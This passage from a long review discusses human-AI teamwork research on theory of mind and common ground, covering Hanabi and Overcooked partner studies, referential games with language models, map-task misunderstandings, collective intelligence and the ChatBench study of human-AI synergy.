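After each game in the 2024 experiment, people rated several statements from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report that people agreed more with "I feel the agent understands me" when the module was on. The average rating was about a third of a standard deviation higher (d = 0.336). With a difference of that size, a random rating of the agent with the module would be higher than a random rating of the agent without it about 59% of the time.

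The paper reports that people in every group felt better understood with the module, but the averages in its appendix do not support this. When only the person could send messages, the average rating fell from 4.00 without the module to 3.59 with it. Across all 68 people, the two averages differ by less than a tenth of a point. These averages seem to use one rating per person, while the statistical test may have used all three, which could explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the finding is less secure than the reported effect size suggests.

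Participants also explained their impressions in their own words, and most felt understood when the agent complemented their work instead of repeating it. That is a sensible clue, but an agent can complement someone's work without understanding them. If its rules always send it to the beef, it will seem to understand a person who likes chopping lettuce, though it would do the same with any partner. An agent can also understand a person without the person noticing. If it correctly infers that its partner is about to fetch a plate and gets there first, the partner may just think it is in the way.

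The researchers did not compare the agent's beliefs with what people were trying to do, so they could not determine whether the agent understood people. Most participants noticed some difference between the two agents, but they could not accurately identify which one understood them better.

### A Hanabi partner that people disliked

The module at least seems to have made people like the agent's behaviour a little more. In the card game Hanabi, a more sophisticated partner had the opposite effect. Players work together to build five piles of cards in order, one for each colour, but each player can see only the other's hand. They can give a limited number of hints, such as which of the partner's cards are red, so a good player has to work out why their partner gave a particular hint at a particular moment.

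In the 2021 study *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, 29 people played three games with each of two agents. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), using a method intended to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question they were asked, on topics such as trust, teamwork and which agent had understood them better. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found Other-Play unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

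A larger experiment shows that people do not dislike agents just because they are learned. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. They added up six answers, including agreement with "The bot understands my intentions", to get a teamwork rating. Some of the best-rated agents had learned by off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions by starting from what the cards and hints themselves reveal.

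The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated their partners. The correlation between score and rating was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. At 0.20, the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Obvious mistakes may have mattered more. Participants could press a button whenever the agent made a questionable move, and 43% of the presses that followed the agent playing a card were for a card it should have known it could not play. If a partner plays a card right after receiving a hint that the card is useless, it is natural to think the partner did not understand the hint.

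### What a questionnaire can detect

These researchers adapted individual questions from earlier work on robots. Others have built more thorough questionnaires, including one for shared mental models. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) ask people how much they agree with 20 statements that begin "Team members have a similar understanding about…". There are four statements on each of five topics: equipment, how to do the work, how to interact, what each member is good at, and timing.

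The questionnaire began as hundreds of published items, and experts judged how well each one fitted its topic. Answers from samples of 287 and 275 people were then used to cut the list to 20. In a further sample of 288, a model with five related factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one. The topics still overlap a good deal. The factors for timing and for how to do the work correlated at 0.84, so people may not distinguish between agreeing on how to do a job and agreeing on when to do it.

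The last sample had 340 people in 100 teams. Differences between teams accounted for only about 27% of the variation in overall ratings, so teammates often gave different ratings of how much they agreed. The validation compared the scale with other questionnaires, such as ones about conflict and learning in teams, but did not check whether teammates' mental models were actually similar. Van Rensburg and colleagues warn that teammates can believe they share mental models when they don't. They cite earlier research in which perceived similarity was associated with team viability, roughly whether a team can keep working together, while actual similarity was associated with performance.

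*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two newer scales for cooperation with AI. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how well a partner cooperates in a single task, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team. Its items cover the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own, because someone who contributes nothing is unlikely to feel part of a team.

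They tested the scales on 409 people in three settings:

| Setting | People | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 94 | A human partner, a rule-based agent or a learned agent |
| Checking facts with a GPT-4o mini chatbot | 182 | How well the chatbot served the user's goal, and how much it did unasked |
| Planning trips in a Tesla | 133 | Nothing; drivers rated a planner they already used |

The researchers chose the trip planner as a borderline case and did not use the teaming scale for it, because the planner does not act like a teammate. They report that both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones and related to other measures largely as expected.

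This is good evidence that the scales detect differences in people's experience, but it is less clear what causes them. In the Hanabi study, people learned whether their partner was human after playing but before filling in the questionnaire, so they may have rated human partners more generously just for being human. The learned agent had also trained with the rule-based one, and such agents tend to make more mistakes with unfamiliar partners, so a lower rating for it could reflect poor play as well as poor cooperation.

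Neither scale can show whether an AI partner understood someone, because the person filling it in cannot see what the partner inferred. Researchers could check this with Zhang and colleagues' recordings by stopping a replay just before a cook picks something up, asking the person which burger they were making, and having the model predict the answer from the game so far. If people felt understood in the games where the model predicted correctly, and not just in the games that went well, their ratings would be some evidence about the agent's theory of mind.

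## A puzzle that one partner sees and the other builds

The two cooks in Overcooked could both see the chopped lettuce, so neither had to describe it. In many joint tasks, one person has the plan and another has the parts, and the work goes wrong unless both mean the same thing by the same words. Since the 1960s, psychologists have used puzzles with this setup to study how people build common ground, the beliefs that partners share and know they share. Several groups have given similar puzzles to language models.

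### How a description becomes a name

Suppose B is on the phone with A, looking for the cumin in A's kitchen cupboard. A says it is in the jar with the blue lid. B sees two blue lids and asks which one. A says it's the small one behind the rice, and B says, "Got it." This exchange contains the four steps of grounding: A presents a description, B asks for clarification, A repairs the description, and B accepts it. If B had known which jar A meant from the first description, they could have skipped the clarification and the repair.

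Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that a contribution to a conversation requires both an utterance and evidence that the listener has understood it well enough for the current purpose. They call this standard the grounding criterion. A listener can provide this evidence by saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by making a sensible next move. The last two prevent an endless exchange in which every acknowledgment needs its own acknowledgment. For example, when B asks how many spoonfuls to use, the question suggests that B has found the jar.

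Carrying on doesn't prove that B understood, though. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a listener who carries on may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand, so B could be holding the paprika.

To prevent B's question, A would have had to describe the jar perfectly the first time, which meant remembering every other lid in the cupboard. According to the principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimise the total work they do together between the first attempt at a description and its acceptance. A rough description followed by one question often takes less work than a perfect description.

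Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs based their account partly on an experiment in which two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in the right order. One director tried describing a figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a rising tone to invite the matcher to say whether this was enough.

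Pairs of people need fewer words each time they return to the same figure. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran an online version with ten tangrams and five rounds. When both partners were people, the average description shrank from 20 words to 6, while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. "The ice skater" might mean nothing to a stranger, but it works for two people who remember settling on it. Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's (1992) account, each reference that a pair accepts adds to their common ground, which the speaker can rely on when choosing the next description.

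### Knowing what a partner cannot see

Adults do not always use theory of mind to interpret what a speaker says, even when knowing what the speaker can see would let them rule out everything else. Keysar, Lin and Barr found this in a well-known 2003 version of the director task. Each participant hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a bag and then moved objects around a grid as a director instructed. The participant knew that the director did not know what was in the bag. When the director asked for the tape, meaning a cassette that both could see, participants often took this to mean the hidden roll, and sometimes they tried to move the bag. The participants, who could presumably all have passed the Sally-Anne test, made this mistake even when they believed that the director was wrong about what the bag contained.

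It was a harsh test, because the hidden object fitted the director's words better than the visible one did. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell found in the same year that listeners use the speaker's point of view from early on, although objects that only the listener can see still distract them. Paula Rubio-Fernández has since questioned whether the director task measures theory of mind or selective attention. That question matters for explaining the mistake but matters less for a team, because the participants knew what the director didn't know and some still reached for the bag.

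Speakers can be just as self-centred. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) cites a 2000 study by Bard and colleagues, who found that people pronounce a landmark's name less clearly the second time they say it, even to a listener who did not hear it the first time.

### Two vast meadows

Li, Gatt and Poesio studied how often two people think they have understood each other when they haven't. They used the HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 conversations in which one person guides another along a route. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ slightly. Some landmarks are missing from one map, and some appear twice on the guide's map but only once on the follower's.

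In one conversation, the guide had two places labelled "vast meadow" and meant the lower one, but the follower had only the upper one. The follower asked about a vast meadow and the guide confirmed it, but each had a different meadow in mind. This happened even though they had presented, queried and accepted the description, as people should under grounding theory. The follower then mentioned that the meadow was just below the blacksmith's, and the guide went along with this, so for a while they both meant the upper one. Later the guide went back to talking about the lower meadow, which the follower could not find.

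Li and colleagues had GPT-5 read all the conversations and record, for each of about 13,000 references, which landmark the speaker meant and which the listener had in mind. The two differed in 1.8% of cases, or about two references per conversation. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps and 12.0% for duplicated landmarks.

The overall rate is approximate. A human annotator checked 504 of the references and found at least one GPT-5 error in 28 of them (5.6%), about three times the rate of misunderstanding that GPT-5 was measuring. GPT-5 could also see the landmarks on both maps, which may have made confusion harder to recognise. In one conversation, the guide mistook the finish for the start, and GPT-5 missed the resulting confusion, which lasted for nearly half the conversation. Even so, annotation errors alone are unlikely to explain why the rate was more than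 50 times higher for duplicated landmarks than for identical ones. People can usually catch a misunderstanding when something sounds odd, but someone whose map shows only one meadow has no reason to question "the vast meadow".

### Forty people and GPT-4.1

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) turns this kind of task into a test for an AI partner. A Helper sees a finished arrangement of four patterned tiles. A Worker has 24 tiles, many of them similar, and has to rebuild the arrangement from the Helper's written instructions. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Half were Helpers and half were Workers, and the model took the other role. Every puzzle used the same tiles in a new arrangement, so a pair that agreed on names for them early would have less to do later.

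For half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. These pairs got significantly more puzzles exactly right (χ² = 11.57, with one degree of freedom). If the picture made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Pairs of people usually get better at such tasks with practice, but neither group improved from one puzzle to the next. Twenty pairs per group may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

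Seeing the work probably made theory of mind less necessary, as in the Overcooked kitchen, because a Helper can object to a wrong tile without working out what the Worker believes.

In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost a shared view made up for it by describing things in more detail and asking more questions. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with the picture as without it. Without it, human Helpers made fewer repairs and the model, as Worker, asked for fewer clarifications. They may have missed mistakes rather than cared less about fixing them. But GPT-4.1 did not always handle questions well. When a Worker asked whether a tile was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction instead of asking the Worker to describe the board.

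Corrections did not always last. One Helper had GPT-4.1 place a cream tile with horizontal lines and then told it to rotate the tile by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the Helper asked for the same tile and had to request the rotation again. The Helper may have assumed that "the cream piece with horizontal lines" now included the rotation. Whether a pair has to settle the same point twice could therefore be a simple test of common ground.

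The partners also developed little shared vocabulary. Most of the phrases for tiles appeared only in the model's messages, which kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person might just say "the checkerboard". The number of phrases that both partners used fell as they did more puzzles, significantly when they shared a view. But when GPT-4.1, as Worker, referred to tiles by the numbers in its code, some human Helpers began to do the same, writing things like "put ID0 on 0,0", although they then had to remember or look up which tile was which.

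The experiment included no human-only pairs, so Poelitz and colleagues had to compare their results with older studies, many of which used speech. They also stress that the findings are specific to GPT-4.1.

### Same words, different baskets

Counting shared words does not reliably measure common ground. A typical measure is the proportion of words in a description that the pair also used for the same object in the previous round. If "dark round basket with two handles" becomes "dark round basket", all three content words are old, so the overlap is 3/3, or 1. The overlap would still be 1 if the listener was thinking of a different dark round basket.

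In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match photographs of 12 baskets over four rounds. When both partners were copies of GPT-5.2, at least 60% of the words in a description came from the previous round, but accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Pairs of people improved from 80% to more than 90%. The model sometimes reused a description that had worked before, but this time its partner picked the wrong basket. Sometimes the partner picked the right basket even though the description was wrong, so a single correct choice does not prove understanding.

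The decline may have been partly a memory problem, because the models could not look back at pictures from earlier rounds. A follow-up study, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), kept those pictures available, and accuracy was high in every condition. The study compared instructions to be informative but concise with explicit instructions to shorten descriptions from round to round.

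With the first set of instructions, GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words per round. With the second, it used about a quarter as many, and by the fifth round it used fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", with a perfect overlap score and 97.5% accuracy. These results resemble those of two people forming conceptual pacts, but GPT-5.5 shortened its descriptions when told to, whereas people do so because they have evidence that their partner will still understand. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the order to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

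Two copies of one model may also read "rect picnic" the same way without negotiating. The tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that this helps. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started at 56% accuracy and reached 99% by the fourth round. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70% by the fifth. GPT-5 mostly described shapes and angles, alone or mixed with comparisons, while people mostly compared the figures to familiar things. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use brief comparisons, as people do, its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people.

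They suggest that partners need to already see the figures in similar ways. In *The Need for a Common Ground*, Pafla, Hancock and colleagues (2024) make the related philosophical argument that people and AI systems may divide the world into objects differently, so a mutual theory of mind has to include negotiating what words refer to.

Training can teach models to form short names. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently* reports that the method in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) shortened messages by up to 26%, although the trained models still did not match people. Because the models learn from examples of people forming short names, the names they form are again weaker evidence of what they believe about their partners.

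Different words are also poor evidence of different beliefs. On some of the maps in the Map Task, the same landmark has two names, such as "old mill" on one map and "mill wheel" on the other. Li, Gatt and Poesio counted 924 misunderstandings when they treated the two names as different landmarks. When they treated them as the same landmark, 685 of those disappeared.

### Asking at the right moment

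An AI partner could avoid many of these problems by asking what the other person means, but early chatbots hardly ever asked. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the next turn for the teacher, counsellor or fundraiser in real conversations. The human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns and the model in 0.6%. In the emotional support conversations, people asked in 3.1% of turns and the model never did. The researchers attributed part of the broader gap in grounding (establishing shared understanding) to training on human preferences, which tends to reward direct answers.

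Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at logs of people using chatbots. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, as did human assistants in a third set of conversations, while the chatbots' users asked in 6% of theirs. Corrections are a better sign of trouble. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants, although the tasks were not the same. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message was a correction or a rewording rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had been one too.

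The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real requests. Older models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never asked a question when the request didn't need one. When a request did need one, they took the right kind of initiative only about 2% of the time. However, RIFTS relies on a program to predict which requests will lead to trouble, and some of the program's choices are debatable. For example, a model fails on "What causes tailbone pain?" unless it asks for clarification, though many users would be happy with a list of common causes.

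Asking more often is not a solution by itself. In the first basket experiment, GPT-5.2 was instructed to confirm when necessary, and in some sessions it ended every turn with a confirmation question. Asking "Is that correct?" after every basket does not show the partner which basket is in doubt. When people asked GPT-5.2 to clarify its descriptions, the answers were sometimes so unhelpful that people stopped asking.

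### Half a maze each

Since both words and questions can mislead, researchers can instead look at what two partners manage to do together. A puzzle that both partners can see is an imperfect test, because one can correct the other's visible mistakes. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) made such corrections harder by giving two AI agents copies of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, so that they had the full map only between them. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk in any way they liked.

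Each maze was six squares by six, and most of the 32 models could solve at least part of one alone. The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance remaining from the last valid position. If the route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

A model might do worse in a pair just because it has trouble combining two half-maps, so the researchers also gave both halves to a single model. About a third of the models did significantly worse this way than with the full map. When each half went to a separate copy of the same model, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone. The copies had the same skills and training, so it is hard to imagine a more predictable partner, but they still had to tell each other what they could see.

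In one failure, two copies of Grok-3 agreed to use coordinates without agreeing on what the numbers meant. One copy read (1,2) as row 1, column 2, while the other read it as column 1, row 2. They were trying to get from (1,1) to (5,5), which are the same squares in either system, so agreeing on the start and the finish didn't expose the problem. The misunderstanding was the same kind as in the vast meadow example, but it affected nearly every square on the map.

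The first message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 tended to open by explaining its coordinate system, describing its half of the map and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but did not clearly say where it was starting. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over, and the score still improved substantially. Because o3 had seen only half the maze at that point, it could not have revealed the route. The message may have helped in other ways, such as by suggesting a plan, but its most obvious contribution was a clear coordinate system.

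The longer two weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less o3 helped. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 tended to copy its style, still proposing coordinates but no longer trying to establish the whole map before moving.

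## People who are good at working out what a chatbot knows

Theory of mind made little difference to the cooks in Overcooked, and the software car sellers made poor use of information about what buyers wanted. Better evidence that theory of mind helps comes from differences between people. Some people improve almost any group they join, and they tend to be good at judging what others think and feel. A study from November 2026 suggests that something similar is true of people who work with a chatbot.

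### Groups that read faces well

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 192 groups of two to five people a mixture of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for just over 40% of the variation in their scores. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence and looked for what went with it:

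| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with collective intelligence |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average score on the eye test | 0.26 |
| Uneven turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |

The eye test is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Test-takers look at photographs of people's eyes and pick which of four words best describes what each person is feeling. Women scored higher on it than men, which largely explained why groups with more women did better.

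A correlation of 0.26 means scores on the eye test account for about 7% of the variation in collective intelligence. The correlation for members' average intelligence is lower, at 0.15, but with this many groups the difference could be due to chance.

Later estimates are smaller. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted it best, and was about twice as important as the members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University. On the same number of groups, *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) reports that the eye test explains between 0% and 3% of the variation in performance, depending on the task, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.17.

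Other researchers doubt that the general factor exists. *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples, found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated co-authors reproduced it, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. Only seven of the samples were independent, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

### The same person in several teams

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, studied teamwork without relying on the disputed factor. They first tested people alone on memory, pattern recognition and a search for the highest value of a hidden function, then randomly assigned each person to up to four teams of three, which did similar tasks together. They used the members' solo scores to predict how well each team would do, and called someone a "team player" if their teams consistently did better than predicted.

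Among 255 people, a score one standard deviation higher on this index was associated with team performance 0.13 standard deviations higher. That is about 65% of the effect of the same difference in skill at the task itself. The index had a correlation of 0.16 with the eye test and only 0.05 with IQ.

The contrast with IQ is partly a result of the adjustment, though. One of the tasks that Weidmann and Deming adjusted for was a modified intelligence test, so the adjustment removed most of what IQ contributes. Without any adjustment, a person's overall effect on their teams correlated at 0.37 with IQ and 0.30 with the eye test. The index's estimated relationship with performance on a new code-breaking task was also positive but not statistically significant. However, an index based on four teams is noisy, which makes a true correlation look smaller.

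Team players may have helped by getting their teammates to try harder, as Weidmann and Deming suggest, rather than by working out what they were thinking. Their teams were more likely to use all the time available, and the benefit held even when members worked on separate parts of a task. *What Drives Team Success?* (2025) adds that team players help more in larger teams and in teams that have worked together before. If encouragement is the main reason they help, the skill might be of little use with a chatbot.

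### What the eye test measures

A person can do well on the eye test without working out what anyone believes, which the Sally-Anne test requires of children, and a good vocabulary helps. *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026) lists other criticisms from recent reviews, including low reliability, scores that vary with culture and education, and uncertainty about which social skill the test measures. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that most people without a relevant condition may also score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them well. According to *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), a newer test that uses AI-generated faces has better statistical properties and predicts teamwork better.

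*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) defends the eye test by citing psychological research that closely connects reading mental states from faces with reasoning about them without such cues. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* provides more direct evidence. It compared face-to-face groups with groups that communicated only by text, and found that the eye test predicted collective intelligence equally well in both. People who are good at reading eyes therefore seem to have a broader skill that still works when they can't see anyone's eyes, as when they type to a chatbot.

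### Alone, then with a chatbot

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann tested this idea on ChatBench, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman published in 2025. It contains the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

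Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Pairing each model with a person narrowed the gap between the two models from 32 points to about six.

The gain with Llama is more surprising, because anyone who copied all its answers would have done worse than the average person working alone. People must have been choosing which answers to accept, or getting better answers by asking differently. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

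For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to a 2021 experiment in which an AI gave people a recommendation and an explanation but could not discuss them. In that experiment, people did worse with the AI than without it on every question the AI got wrong. This result makes it less likely that the gains in ChatBench are an artifact of the analysis, although the tasks and AI systems also differed.

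### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether being good with an AI is a different skill from being good at the questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is at the same time. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

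The analysis works as follows:

1. Each question gets two difficulties, one for people working alone and one for people working with an AI.
2. Each person gets two abilities, a solo ability from the questions they answered alone and a collaborative ability from those they answered with the AI.
3. Because a few answers reveal little about one person, the method pulls extreme estimates towards the average.
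4. A simpler version gives each person a single ability, and the researchers compare how well the two versions predict answers that they held back.

Suppose two people each get two of three questions right on their own. They then work with GPT-4o on equally hard questions, and one gets eight of nine right while the other gets five. They have about the same solo ability, but the first seems to have more collaborative ability.

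The version with two abilities was clearly better at predicting the held-back answers. Across all 667 people, the two abilities correlated at 0.34, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.54. So people who did well alone tended to do well with an AI, but there were many exceptions.

Solo and collaborative ability may be more closely related than the correlation of 0.34 suggests. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which measures solo ability more precisely. Solo ability accounts for about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability if the correlation is 0.34 and about 41% if it is 0.64, so more than half of the variation is unexplained in either case.

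Collaborative ability is also a broad category that includes asking a clear question, noticing a bad answer and deciding when to give in. Only some of these skills obviously involve thinking about what the AI knows.

### Scoring theory of mind from prompts

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether theory of mind explains some of the rest by having GPT-4.1 read what each person typed while working on a question and score it from 0 to 5. People scored high if they told the chatbot what they already knew, asked whether it could be wrong, or explained what kind of answer they needed. People scored low for typing "answer this question" without including the question, or for asking how many years are in a decade.

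People with higher scores did better with the AI. Beyond any link with solo success, each extra point was associated with 0.65 more units of ability (interval 0.02 to 1.26). For someone with an even chance of answering correctly, 0.65 units would raise that chance to 66%. The low end of the interval would raise it to 50.5% and the high end to 78%, so the benefit could be almost nothing or large.

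Riedl and Weidmann emphasise that the scores did not predict solo success, but their estimate for solo work was too imprecise to rule out a substantial link (0.40 per point, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99). The evidence that theory of mind matters *more* with an AI is the estimate of 0.65, whose interval only just excludes zero.

The first scoring guide also gave credit for saying hello and thank you, which has little to do with working out what a chatbot knows. A narrower guide counted only reasoning about the AI's knowledge, beliefs and abilities, and the estimate rose to 1.53. However, people's scores differed much less under the narrower guide, and multiplying each estimate by the typical spread between people gives about 0.6 in both cases. The narrower scores are therefore not much better at predicting who will do well, but the result does not depend on giving credit for politeness.

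### Would a good prompt do as well?

The study did not assign people to think harder about the chatbot, so it cannot show that doing so caused their success. A clear prompt may also get a good reply whatever its writer was thinking. For example, someone may have learned from a colleague to write "explain this step by step" without knowing why it works.

Riedl and Weidmann tried to rule this out. They had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of the AI's replies and compared these ratings with people's theory-of-mind scores on *other* questions, so that a single well-written prompt could not produce the link. The link remained, and it became stronger when they controlled for the length, readability and spelling of the prompts. People's solo ability did not predict the quality of the replies. The same person also got better replies on questions where their theory-of-mind score was higher than usual. A fixed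 trait such as experience with chatbots cannot easily explain this, but the person's mood or interest in a question could.

One of the study's control variables provides evidence against this. The more a person's messages differed from the original wording of the question, the worse the AI's replies were. Pasting in the whole question gives a chatbot the information it needs, and doing so requires no insight into what the chatbot knows beyond recognizing that it cannot see the screen.

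The scores are another weak point. Riedl and Weidmann paid 32 people to rate 120 of the conversations with nearly the same instructions. Agreement between single raters was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They report 0.83 for the raters' combined judgement, but a standard formula gives that figure for the average of 32 raters, and only about five people rated each conversation. For five raters, the formula gives 0.43.

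GPT-4.1's scores agreed with the human averages at 0.42, which is respectable given how noisy those averages are. Nine sets of ratings from seven language models agreed with each other far better. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could all be scoring something else, such as talkativeness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, the main result was about the same.

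Researchers could learn more from an experiment like the one Galinsky and colleagues ran with petrol-station buyers than from further adjustments. They could tell some people to consider, before each message, what the chatbot knows and where it might go wrong, and give others generic advice on writing clear prompts. If only the second group improved, or if both improved equally, good prompts would be the simpler explanation.

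### Only one side adapts

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for people who did better with the AI on questions of a particular difficulty than their general ability would predict, but found no sign of this. They take this to mean that the human adapts to the AI but the AI does not adapt to the human. If both were adapting, they argue, each pair should develop its own strengths and weaknesses.

They may be right about these two models, but the evidence is indirect. Each person answered a given question only once, and the test could have missed small effects. An AI that adapted equally well to everyone would also leave no such pattern, because everyone would gain. A better test would examine the AI's replies, for example by checking whether it explains a formula differently to someone who has just misused it.

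Suppose the reading is correct, and a user finds out that a chatbot chooses the right formula but tends to lose minus signs. The user checks the signs and gets the right answer. This is theory of mind, at least in the practical sense of predicting what a partner will do. But the chatbot has no information that this user is weak on formulas or is checking the signs, so nothing would prompt it to remind a user who forgets. The user therefore has a useful model of the chatbot without the two sharing a model of the task.

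A one-sided fit, in which only the user adjusts to the AI, may be enough for a short quiz. But the user has to adjust again whenever the AI changes.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn what to adjust for. They define an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. At its simplest, a user's mental model of the AI is a guess about which side of that line each case falls on.

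In their game, objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also override Marvin, but earned nothing for doing so. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

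In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue ones. The player worked out that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds.

Players did better when one simple rule described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, and worse when objects had more features to keep track of. They also did better when the errors were consistent. If Marvin was sometimes right about the problem objects but never wrong about the others, players gradually learned what to do. If it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of players' choices were the best ones, even late in the game. This is partly because accepting Marvin's judgement of one of those other objects then earned players an average of only 1 cent.

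These results probably somewhat overstate how well people learn an AI's errors. To remove careless players, Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter, which may have included people who tried to find the pattern and couldn't. A chatbot's errors are also much harder to learn than Marvin's, because a question in plain English has no short list of features like size and colour. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that researchers have rarely compared how different patterns of error affect human-AI teams.

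People also have expectations about an AI's abilities before they see how it performs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic.

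Feedback corrected most of this within about six sets. After 16 sets, people still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a high-scoring person, although Kelly and colleagues had chosen AI partners whose scores matched the humans'. People who expect an AI to be good at everything have little reason to look for its small circles.

People can also fail to use correct advice. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that in most cases where working with GPT-4o made people in ChatBench do worse, the AI's advice had been correct.

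### A better AI that makes the team worse

Once a user has learned where an AI goes wrong, a more accurate version can leave them worse off. Bansal and colleagues report finding this in earlier work, and Marvin's payoffs show how it happens. Suppose 10 of every 100 objects are small circles and 5 are large squares. The old Marvin misjudges only the small circles. A player who knows this overrides Marvin on those, accepts the other 90 judgements and earns 360 cents.

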